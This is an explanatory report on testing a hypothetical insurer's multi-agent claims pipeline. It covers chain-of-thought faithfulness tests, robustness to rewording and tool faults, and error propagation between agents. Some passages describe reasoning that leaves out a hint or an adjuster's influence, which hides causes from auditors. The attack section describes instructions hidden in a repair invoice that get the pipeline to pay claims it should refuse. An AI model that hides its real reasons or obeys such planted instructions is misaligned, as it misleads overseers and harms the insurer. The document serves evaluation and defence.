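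How much explanations help also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, all five predictors often expected the answer to change when it didn't, and explanations reduced this error. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points of accuracy, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Inconsistent models also limit the possible gain. Qwen 3 32B didn't always give the same answer to the same case, so even a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of only 0.78. The measured gain was 0.36.

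The average gain varied widely by subject, from 0.06 on the moral dilemmas to 0.43 on diabetes. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with a gain of −0.30. An insurer therefore can't assume that a figure measured on medical records will hold for water damage claims.

Evidence on model size is mixed. Gains rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a much stronger trend with a different test, in which a model edits an input to reverse its own answer. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models may simply be better at writing such edits, whether or not their ordinary explanations are more faithful.

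All seven datasets have two possible answers, which suits a decision to pay or refuse but not the wording of a letter. Karvonen and colleagues extend prediction tests to open-ended behaviour. Their software finds something unexpected in a model's responses, then edits the prompt and samples new responses to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the software renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. In models that reason at length, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with access to the chain of thought.

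### Whether silence about a hint is unfaithful

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chain of thought can mislead people about how a model works. In the paper's illustration, a model is asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. It writes that 2 + 3 = 23 but then compares 6 with 5 and correctly answers yes, so it can't have used the sum it wrote.

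Much of the evidence for this view comes from hint tests, but Zaman and Srivastava think those tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation runs in many parts at once, so any short account of it has to leave things out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe other reasoning the model really did.

They first reproduced the usual result. On three sets of questions, hint tests labelled as unfaithful about 80% or more of three small models' switched answers. They then applied other tests to the chains that had failed. The table shows how many passed when the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion and the questions came from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions.

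| Model | Passed the filler-token test | Passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 of 233 | 25 of 191 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 of 54 | 32 of 34 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 of 24 | 13 of 15 |

The Llama figures for unlearning are high, but that test covers only cases in which the model gives the hinted answer even without a chain of thought. A pass shows that the model has knowledge related to a step and that this knowledge affects its answer. It doesn't show that the written reasoning led to the answer. The filler-token results are better evidence of whether it did, and they are lower for both Llama models.

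Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each answer 128 times. If a model leaves out the hint only because its account is short, some of its other attempts should include it. They estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The published figure is an average over questions. With the professor's hint, it came close to 0.9 at 16 attempts for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models.

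More samples hardly helped the small models with two other kinds of hint, one that put the answer in the prompt's metadata and one that marked it with black squares. A larger reasoning model, Qwen 3 32B, improved with all three kinds, but least with these two. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, and they take the contrast between the hints as a sign that the measure can separate incomplete reasoning from unfaithful reasoning.

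That inference is weak, because faithful@k rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint at all. If 4 of 40 samples mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88. If 1 of 128 samples mentions it, faithful@16 is only about 0.13. Steep and flat curves can therefore come from the same random process with different starting rates. A claimant also receives only one letter, so it doesn't help them that the drafter would have mentioned the real reason in another version.

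Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the tester adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning. The indirect effect is the change when she leaves the hint out but substitutes the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose the drafter gives "refuse" a probability of 0.30 with no hint, 0.50 with the hint and its old reasoning, and 0.55 with no hint and its new reasoning:

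direct effect = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

indirect effect = 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25

Zaman and Srivastava restricted this analysis to chains that never mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning helped to produce the answer even though it didn't mention the hint, and wasn't just added afterwards. The direct effect was usually larger when the metadata gave away the answer. For Qwen 3 32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the reasoning worked against the hint.

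The researchers' judge model is a weak point. On 100 cases they labelled by hand, its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, which implies it caught 5 of 16 real acknowledgements and reported 9 that weren't there. They repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests on reasoning chains that contained none of the hint's words and found the same overall pattern.

The reply refutes the claim that silent reasoning has no effect on the answer, but such reasoning is still not a reliable guide to causes. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a hinted model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear, which let it reach the suggested answer. If the drafter reinterprets the policy in the same way to agree with an adjuster, its reasoning does produce the refusal, but an auditor who reads that reasoning will still miss the adjuster's influence. Some evidence of unfaithfulness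 does not depend on hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found that models sometimes answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a coherent argument each time.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing

To check the tests, researchers need chains of thought whose faithfulness they already know. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built tasks whose output shows which intermediate steps the model must have carried out, which gave them 3,066 labelled chains from ten models. They scored each test by how often it ranks a faithful chain above an unfaithful one, where guessing would give 0.5. Most tests scored close to 0.5. The best reached 0.70 for whole chains, and another reached 0.59 for single steps.

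These results may not apply to every use of the tests because, as Sun warns, such labels remain tied to the tasks that produced them. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study with human labels, is no more encouraging. According to its subtitle, detection "fails where models are wrong". This matters to the insurer because it most wants explanations for its 60 wrong decisions.

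Sun and colleagues compared tests by training models, using a framework called FaithMATE. If two tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its score on the other. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model on the best chain. In some runs, they also trained it to avoid the worst. They used three open-weight models and two sets of questions, then measured the trained models with the four corruption tests, CC-SHAP and unlearning.

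| Trained to score better on | Measured with | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| A corruption test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 cases |
| Unlearning | The other five tests | 47 of 55 cases |
| A corruption test | Another corruption test | 96 of 144 cases |

Training on unlearning gave the most consistent benefits. Gains from training on one corruption test carried over less well to the other corruption tests, although these tests look more alike. Overall, scores improved in 96 of the 144 cases. About half would have improved by chance if training on one test didn't affect the others, so the result suggests a real but loose connection. Training models to react to added mistakes made their paraphrasing scores worse in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because the added-mistakes test rewards sensitivity to changes while the paraphrasing test rewards stability.

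The gains were also small, with the best average transfer from a corruption test to unlearning reaching 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues got larger gains by merging two separately trained models. In one merged Llama model, the early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but the paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal of zero. They left out hint tests because the results depend so much on how one identifies an acknowledgement, so FaithMATE doesn't test whether any of this training would make a model more open about hints.

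A model advertised as having "improved faithfulness" may therefore have improved on only one test. The insurer should ask the supplier which test it used in training and check the model with a different one.

### What the insurer can infer from each test

| Test | What the insurer needs | What a good result supports | What a bad result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Prompts and reasoning text | The drafter reports this kind of influence | The drafter leaves out a known influence |
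| Corruption | A way to feed edited reasoning back in | The decision depends on the written reasoning | The drafter can decide without it |
| Unlearning | Weights and long computing time | Knowledge in at least one step affects the decision | Very little, since the unlearning may have failed |
| CC-SHAP | Answer probabilities and many runs | The same parts of the claim drive the decision and the reasons | The reasons respond to something else |
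| Prediction | Prompts and outputs | The letters help readers anticipate similar decisions | The letters don't help, or mislead |

An insurer that buys access to a closed model can run the hint and prediction tests, and perhaps some corruption tests. It should run them on the final letter as well as the drafter's reasoning, because the reviewer may rewrite the reasons for the drafter's decision. The letter can then be unfaithful even if both models describe their own work accurately.

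These scores describe the drafter's behavior over many claims, so they can't show whether a single letter is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* identifies this as a gap in earlier research. When a claimant disputes a refusal, the engineer can test that claim directly, using the method of Karvonen and colleagues. Suppose the drafter refuses the flooded-kitchen claim in 27 of 30 runs. The engineer changes "reported nine weeks later" to "reported the next day", leaves everything else alone, and gets 9 refusals in 30. The late report affected the decision, so a letter that cites only the leak exclusion has left out a cause.

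## Measuring robustness to reworded requests, faults and attacks

The engineer altered a fact when she changed the date of the late report, so a good pipeline might well change its decision. Robustness tests instead make changes that should not affect the decision, such as adding a few spelling mistakes or making a search tool fail once before it works. If the decisions get worse, the pipeline is not fully robust.

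### The common recipe

The tester picks a family of harmless changes, runs the tasks without them to get a baseline, runs the tasks again with them, and compares the results. Rabanser and colleagues do this with three families. For prompt robustness, they reword the request. For environment robustness, they alter the format of data and tools, for example by renaming a field or writing a date differently. For fault robustness, they make tools time out or return errors. The score is the same ratio each time:

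robustness = min(accuracy with the changes / accuracy without them, 1)

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, documented evidence, and an operating envelope, which is the set of conditions the claim covers. The insurer's envelope might include short search outages and insurance claims typed in a hurry on a phone, but exclude insurance claims in languages the insurer doesn't accept.

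Rewording must also leave the right answer unchanged. If a paraphrase turns "I noticed a drip in March" into "It has been dripping since March", the new version suggests a gradual leak. The adjusters' original decision may then no longer be right, and the test would penalise a drafter that had read the claim correctly. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a test of 16 medical models, screens its rewordings in stages. Several models trained to detect implication check that the original and the reworded version imply each other, two judge models filter what is left, and a clinical expert audits the result. Screening normally removes some rewordings; *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) kept 262 of its 285 rewritten prompts.

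### What a ratio of 0.90 hides

Suppose the insurer rewords its 200 test claims and accuracy falls from 140 to 126. The ratio is 126 / 140 = 0.90. The individual claims look less stable:

| | Right when reworded | Wrong when reworded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 116 | 24 | 140 |
| Wrong originally | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

The rewording turned 24 correct decisions wrong and 10 wrong decisions right, changing the outcome of 34 claims (17%). The ratio reflects only the net loss of 14 correct decisions. If 20 decisions had changed in each direction, the ratio would have been a perfect 1.00, even though phrasing would have changed the answer for 40 claimants.

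*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers.

The ratio also doesn't reflect the pipeline's original accuracy. A pipeline that gets 80 of the 200 claims right in both versions scores 1.00, although it makes 46 more mistakes on the reworded claims than the insurer's pipeline. The insurer should therefore report both accuracies, along with how many claims changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

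Comparing the same claims before and after also gives a more precise estimate. The standard error of the fall in accuracy is √(34 − 14²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.029, so the 95% interval for the fall of 0.07 runs from about 0.01 to 0.13. If the insurer had used 200 different claims for the second test, the standard error would have been about 0.047, and the interval would have included zero. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, compares systems question by question for this reason.

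Some of the 34 outcomes would have changed without rewording. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of a judge model, an unchanged rerun moved the total score by only about a point but changed 21.2% of individual outcomes. If rerunning the original claims changes 20 outcomes, the rewording probably accounts for about 14 of the 34.

A test of a specific kind of wording needs an ordinary paraphrase as a second baseline. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether a hesitant tone hurts claimants. The tone's effect should be larger than both the variation between unchanged reruns and the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. *Compared to What?* (2026) ran both checks on 100 medical cases. Some effects were larger than the rerun variation but no larger than the effect of a paraphrase, so in those cases the models were reacting to new wording in general.

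### Average and worst case

If the insurer rewords each claim several times, it can calculate more than one kind of accuracy. Suppose it writes five versions of each claim, and the pipeline gets 90 claims right in all five versions, 60 right in three of the five, and 50 wrong in all five.

| Score | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Every right decision, out of 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Worst case | Claims right in all five versions | 0.45 |
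| Best case | Claims right in at least one version | 0.75 |

An honest claimant sends one version without knowing which wording works best, so the average score describes their chances fairly well. The worst-case score is more relevant when someone can choose the wording on purpose, or when a single wrong decision would have serious consequences. The worst-case score also depends on how many versions the tester tries, because each added version can lower it but never raise it. A score of 0.45 from five versions therefore isn't comparable with one from twenty.

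For image classifiers, researchers can sometimes prove that no sufficiently small change to the pixels will alter the answer. Such guarantees carry over poorly to text because there is no natural measure of a small change in meaning. Adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result depends on how the tester measures distance between texts and which model converts them into numbers for comparison. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) offer a form of certification for language models, but it covers random changes to a prompt, not the worst possible change.

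### How sensitive models are to wording

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, applied harmless changes to the questions in widely used benchmarks. A judge model examined samples of the changed questions, and people labelled samples of the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question still contained everything needed to answer it.

The table shows results for four of the eight models, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of that kind.

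| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt all four models' performance more than paraphrases did. That may be partly because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. As Romanou and colleagues point out, a model's rewrite tends to standardise the language, which could make a question easier. An insurer that tests its system on claims reworded by a language model could therefore get a score that is too high. Real claims with the names removed, or rewordings by people typing on phones, would be a harder and more realistic test.

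Real messages also contain several flaws at once. Accuracy fell as typos increased in both large open-weight models tested this way, and some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3 8B's performance by up to about 45% on one benchmark. Chain-of-thought reasoning helped only a little. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss under three word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. When an insurer is choosing a supplier, the model that does best on tidy test questions may therefore not do best on customers' messages.

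Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score, the share of the variance in correctness that arises within questions:

brittleness = variance between versions of the same question / total variance

For the insurer's five versions, only the 60 mixed claims contribute to the numerator. They make up 30% of the claims and were answered correctly 60% of the time, so the numerator is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.072. The total variance is 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.233, so the brittleness score is 0.072 / 0.233 ≈ 0.31. The researchers found scores of roughly a half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial ones.

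The score is easy to misread because it is a share of variance. If a pipeline has the same 95% chance of getting each claim right, all its variance lies within claims and its brittleness is 1, yet it is much better than the insurer's pipeline on any wording. Romanou and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high brittleness of some benchmarks, where models have become so good that few questions are still consistently hard.

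Other results from 2026 are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no statistically reliable change in the behaviour of four models across its 262 rewritten prompts. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, the best-performing agents were often not the most stable, and a smaller Qwen3 model had a stability rate of 79.6%, against 69.7% for a larger one. An insurer therefore can't assume that a better-performing or larger model will be more stable.

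The insurer's own instructions to the drafter are another source of variation. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to label tasks as exposed to automation or not, then reworded the model's instructions in three ways without changing any rule. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, 84% to 89% of the new labels matched the old ones. Better instructions may reduce this variation. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable under changes of style, and that stable prompts tended to use specialist terms and explicit directions.

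None of these results can replace a test of the whole pipeline. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found that robustness rankings can change when the same model runs inside a different agent architecture.

### Consistency across identical runs

*Brittlebench* ran each version of a question only once, so its scores include ordinary run-to-run variation, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. The tester has to repeat identical tasks to measure that variation separately.

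Rabanser and colleagues call the result outcome consistency. They run each task K times, take the share of runs that succeed, p̂, and average this score over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

A task that an agent solves in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes in five score only 0.04. Five failures score a perfect 1, because the agent is entirely consistent. (A preprint from February 2026 has a different formula, which gives every mixed record the same score. In the later version, the researchers thank readers for spotting the mistake.)

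With few runs, this measure is too generous. Let p be the true chance of success. Even if the runs are independent, p̂ will usually land a little above or below p, and squaring turns errors in both directions into extra consistency on average. The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/K, so the expected score is:

E[(2p̂ − 1)²] = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

The last term is the bias. An agent that succeeds or fails by the toss of a coin has p = 0.5 and a true consistency of zero, but five runs give it an expected score of 4 × 0.25 / 5 = 0.2. Three runs would give it 0.33, and a single run always gives 1. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable without a correction:

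corrected consistency = (K × score − 1) / (K − 1)

For the task with four successes in five runs, the value falls from 0.36 to (5 × 0.36 − 1) / 4 = 0.20. Counting pairs of runs gives the same answer, since six of the ten possible pairs have matching outcomes and 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.20. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also uses pairs of distinct calls to correct its estimates of how unstable judge models are.

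Two other common and more practical measures are pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass∧k, the chance that all k succeed. With a success rate of 0.8 per attempt, five attempts give a pass@k of 0.9997 and a pass∧k of 0.33. A programmer who can discard bad attempts may care about pass@k, but pass∧k is more relevant to the insurer, which sends out whatever letter it gets.

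An agent can also reach the same decision in different ways. Suppose the drafter searches the policy, checks the date and writes the letter in one run, and checks the date before searching in another. Rabanser and colleagues measure this in two ways:

- Distributional consistency compares how often each type of action occurs. It is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of proportions. The two runs use the same actions equally often, so they score 1.
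- Sequence consistency compares the order. It is 1 minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. The two runs need two edits over three actions, so they score 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33.

Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then averages the results. The score is e raised to the negative of that average, so an average of 0.5 gives a score of e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61.

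High consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which should produce different ideas each time. Varying the order of actions can also help an agent get around an obstacle. An insurer's system is clearly faulty if it decides identical claims differently, but if it only runs harmless checks in a different order, that may matter only to the person auditing the trace.

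### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only its 26 tasks without known errors. An agent passes a τ-bench task only if it leaves the airline's database in the correct final state.

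| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times without changes | Low outcome consistency for all models |
| Rewording | Wrote five versions of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments | Large differences between models |
| Environment | Changed names, dates and the layout of data | Most models close to the maximum |
| Faults | Triggered time-outs, server errors and similar faults on 20% of calls | Most models close to the maximum |

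The finding on consistency is fairly secure, because the bias from using five runs can only have made the agents look more consistent than they were. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

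The agents handled technical faults better than reworded requests, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. They argue that an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited harm, whereas a research agent in GAIA that misreads a question may follow the wrong search for many steps. The insurer's pipeline, with its fixed roles and few tools, is probably closer to the airline agent.

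But the fault test was much milder than its 20% initial fault rate suggests. In the published outline of the code, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error to the agent, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Faults therefore reach the agent on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2% of calls, and a task with ten calls has about a 19% chance of including even one, whereas the rewording test changed every task. The results show that agents cope with rare faults, but they don't establish that faults are easier to handle than unfamiliar wording.

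The rewording test also has weaknesses. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and the protocol describes no filtering beyond removing formatting debris and texts under ten characters. In one GAIA-style example, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

Rabanser and colleagues also note that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks and that they tested each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They add that setting the temperature to zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform well. With 26 airline tasks, each is worth almost 4 percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little.

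An insurer testing how its pipeline handles faults should make the tool fail where the agent can see the error, then read what the agent does. Suppose the policy search fails on every claim, and the drafter treats the error as "no clause covers this" and refuses them all. If refusal is correct for 120 of the 200 claims, accuracy is 0.60 and the fault robustness ratio is 0.60 / 0.70 ≈ 0.86. The ratio looks good even though the pipeline decided every claim without reading the policy. The insurer would find the problem by counting how often the drafter retried, asked a person for help or continued despite the error. It would also see which errors the drafter passes on to the reviewer.

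### Attack success rates

An attacker who hides an instruction in a repair invoice looks for the one change that works, so average robustness is a poor measure of the danger. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of their goals that attackers achieve. If hidden instructions get the insurer's pipeline to pay 5 of 100 claims it should refuse, the rate is 0.05.

The figure depends heavily on effort. If each attempt has a chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is:

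1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.05, a claimant who can submit an invoice 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But if five of 100 claims are always vulnerable and the other 95 never are, resubmitting doesn't help and the rate stays at 0.05. An insurer that tests each claim only once can't tell which case applies.

Published comparisons have overlooked differences in the number of attempts each attack method gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported success rates of 0.89 for one method and 0.31 for another. The first method could succeed with any of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one response. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests,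 with no attack technique, to an older Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

The choice of goals also matters. One set of supposedly harmful requests included ten about political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Errors by the judge model can also create apparent differences between systems. In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 0.50 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

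Even if none of 100 independent attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) focuses on such rare events, for which small tests are especially uninformative. Testing a fixed list of attacks also doesn't measure how well the pipeline would resist an attacker who studies it and invents a new one.

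Researchers, like ISO/IEC and NIST, disagree over whether resistance to attacks counts as robustness or security. Qi and colleagues treat safety and robustness as one dimension and privacy and system security as another, and they include attack success among the signals to check before releasing an agent. Pan and colleagues count hostile conditions as part of the operating envelope. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their robustness scores and argue that an attack can affect consistency, robustness, predictability and safety at once.

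Whichever heading the insurer chooses, it shouldn't average attack results with its other robustness scores. Suppose its rewording ratio is 0.90 and 0.95 of attacks fail when the attacker gets a single attempt, for an average of about 0.93. If the attacker instead gets 20 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, only 0.36 of attacks fail and the average drops to 0.63, although the pipeline hasn't changed.

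## How errors spread and get corrected among several agents

Testing each of the insurer's three agents separately may not show how well the whole pipeline will perform, because each agent works with what the previous one passes on. Qi, Ma and colleagues warn that an early error becomes harder to trace with each round of work (*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, 2026). The insurer therefore has to measure what happens to errors between agents.

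### Why the stage scores don't simply combine

The traces of the 200 test claims give these counts:

| Event | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever finds the right clauses | 160 of 200 | 0.80 |
| Drafter decides correctly with the right clauses | 120 of 160 | 0.75 |
| Drafter decides correctly with the wrong clauses | 0 of 40 | 0 |
| Reviewer repairs a wrong draft | 24 of 80 | 0.30 |
| Reviewer spoils a right draft | 4 of 120 | 0.03 |

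The drafter writes 120 right drafts and 80 wrong ones. The reviewer corrects 24 of the wrong drafts but makes 4 of the right ones wrong. This leaves 120 + 24 − 4 = 140 right decisions out of 200, so the pipeline's accuracy is 0.70.

The share of right drafts is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, because the retriever and drafter must both succeed for a draft to be right. The reviewer's rate can't be multiplied in the same way, because the reviewer can turn a wrong draft into a right one, or a right draft into a wrong one. Including it gives 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.18, which is far too low.

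The reviewer doesn't even have a fixed accuracy of its own. With the same repair and spoiling rates, it would end up with 63% right decisions if half the drafts it received were right, and 90% if nine in ten were. A better formula uses both rates:

final accuracy = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)r

Here q is the share of drafts that are right, s is the share of right drafts that the reviewer makes wrong, and r is the share of wrong drafts that it corrects. For the insurer, the share of drafts that are right after review is 0.60 × 0.967 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.70.

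The formula also shows that a reviewer repairs more drafts than it spoils only if q is below r / (r + s), which is 0.90 here. If the insurer bought a drafter that got 95% of claims right, the same reviewer would lower accuracy to about 93%. In practice its repair rate would probably change too, because a better drafter's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. The insurer therefore has to rerun the whole pipeline whenever it replaces an agent.

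### Propagation, containment and recovery

Three rates describe what happens to the 80 wrong drafts:

propagation = wrong drafts that lead to a wrong final decision / all wrong drafts = 56 / 80 = 0.70

containment = wrong drafts that the pipeline stops / all wrong drafts = 24 / 80 = 0.30

recovery = wrong drafts that end in a right decision / all wrong drafts = 24 / 80 = 0.30

Containment equals recovery here only because rewriting is the reviewer's one way to stop a draft. If the reviewer could also hold doubtful drafts for an adjuster, and it held 10 more wrong drafts, containment would rise to 34 / 80 ≈ 0.43, but recovery would stay at 0.30 until the adjuster decided those claims.

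None of these rates includes the four correct drafts that the reviewer made wrong. The insurer should report those separately because they account for 4 of its 60 wrong decisions.

It also helps to calculate the rates separately for errors that began in retrieval and errors that began in drafting. Every one of the retriever's 40 failures led to a wrong draft, so propagation from retriever to drafter is 1. Suppose that 18 of the reviewer's 24 repairs were to drafts based on the right clauses and 6 to drafts based on the wrong ones. Containment is then 18 / 40 = 0.45 for drafting errors and 6 / 40 = 0.15 for retrieval errors. A reviewer that sees only the clauses the drafter saw can catch a reasoning error, but it will rarely notice that a clause is missing. Letting it search the policy might help more than improving its instructions.

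### Agents with the same blind spots

Suppose the insurer adds a second reviewer with the same repair rate. If the two reviewers made their mistakes independently, both would miss a wrong draft 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% of the time, and about 39 of the 80 wrong drafts would get through. But if both run on the same model with similar instructions, the second may miss exactly the drafts that the first missed. All 56 would still get through, at extra cost. The general formula is:

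P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here m is each reviewer's chance of missing an error, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for identical ones. With ρ = 0.5, about 48 wrong drafts pass review.

The drafter and the first reviewer can also miss the same errors. If the drafter misreads a clause, a reviewer built on the same model may well do the same. Suppose the insurer tests the reviewer on mistakes that its staff inserted into good drafts, and the reviewer repairs 60% of them. The formula for final accuracy would then predict 0.82 for the pipeline, while its actual accuracy is 0.70.

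To estimate the overlap, the insurer could have the reviewer's model draft all 200 claims too. If it also got 80 wrong, and its errors were independent of the drafter's, both would be wrong on about 0.4 × 0.4 × 200 = 32 claims. Suppose the actual number is 70. Some of those claims are hard for any model, so the insurer should repeat the exercise with an equally accurate model from another supplier. If that model shares 50 errors with the drafter, the other 20 are a rough estimate of the extra shared errors caused by using one model for both roles.

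### Injecting faults into agents and messages

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to reproduce by waiting for them on a live system. In fault injection, the tester causes them on purpose. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed example, with 15 types of fault. The last column of the table adds examples from the insurer's pipeline.

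| Where the fault enters | Types of fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Unclear roles, blind trust in another agent, contradictory instructions, vague instructions | The reviewer's instructions tell it to accept every draft |
| An agent's outputs or memory | Unworkable plans, missing constraints, lost memory, too little context, invented facts, wrong tools, wrong values, malformed tool calls | The clause reaching the drafter says 30 days instead of 14 |
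| Message delivery | Messages returned to their sender, repeated many times, or sent to the wrong agents | The reviewer gets the same draft five times |

A second model (GPT-5-mini) introduces faults that depend on meaning by rewriting the text so that it still reads well but is wrong. Software introduces the other faults, for instance by deleting early messages or breaking the format of a tool call.

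Jia and colleagues tested three existing systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT passes a programming task along a chain of specialised agents, which also share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents judges each answer and sends faulty ones back for correction. In Camel, a user agent and an assistant agent work through online shopping tasks together. The main measure, the robustness score, is the number of tasks solved with the fault divided by the number solved without it, similar to the ratio for single agents.

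| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan | 44–56% | Above 89% |
| Unclear roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | Up to 14% | 17–41% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

Message faults did little harm to MetaGPT, which still scored above 93% because ordinary code filters out repeated and misdirected messages before an agent reads them. The other two systems have no message layer to disturb. When important information went missing, MetaGPT scored above 90%, since later agents could find it in the shared pool, while Camel scored about 67%.

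To test blind trust, Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judging agent to trust the answers it received without checking them, then put errors into those answers. GPT-5 obeyed and the system collapsed, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and caught the errors. They conclude that stronger models can make a system less robust when recovery depends on disobeying a bad instruction. A less obedient model might also ignore a good instruction, so choosing one for this reason would be a mistake. The insurer would do better to control who can edit the reviewer's prompt and to test the pipeline after every edit.

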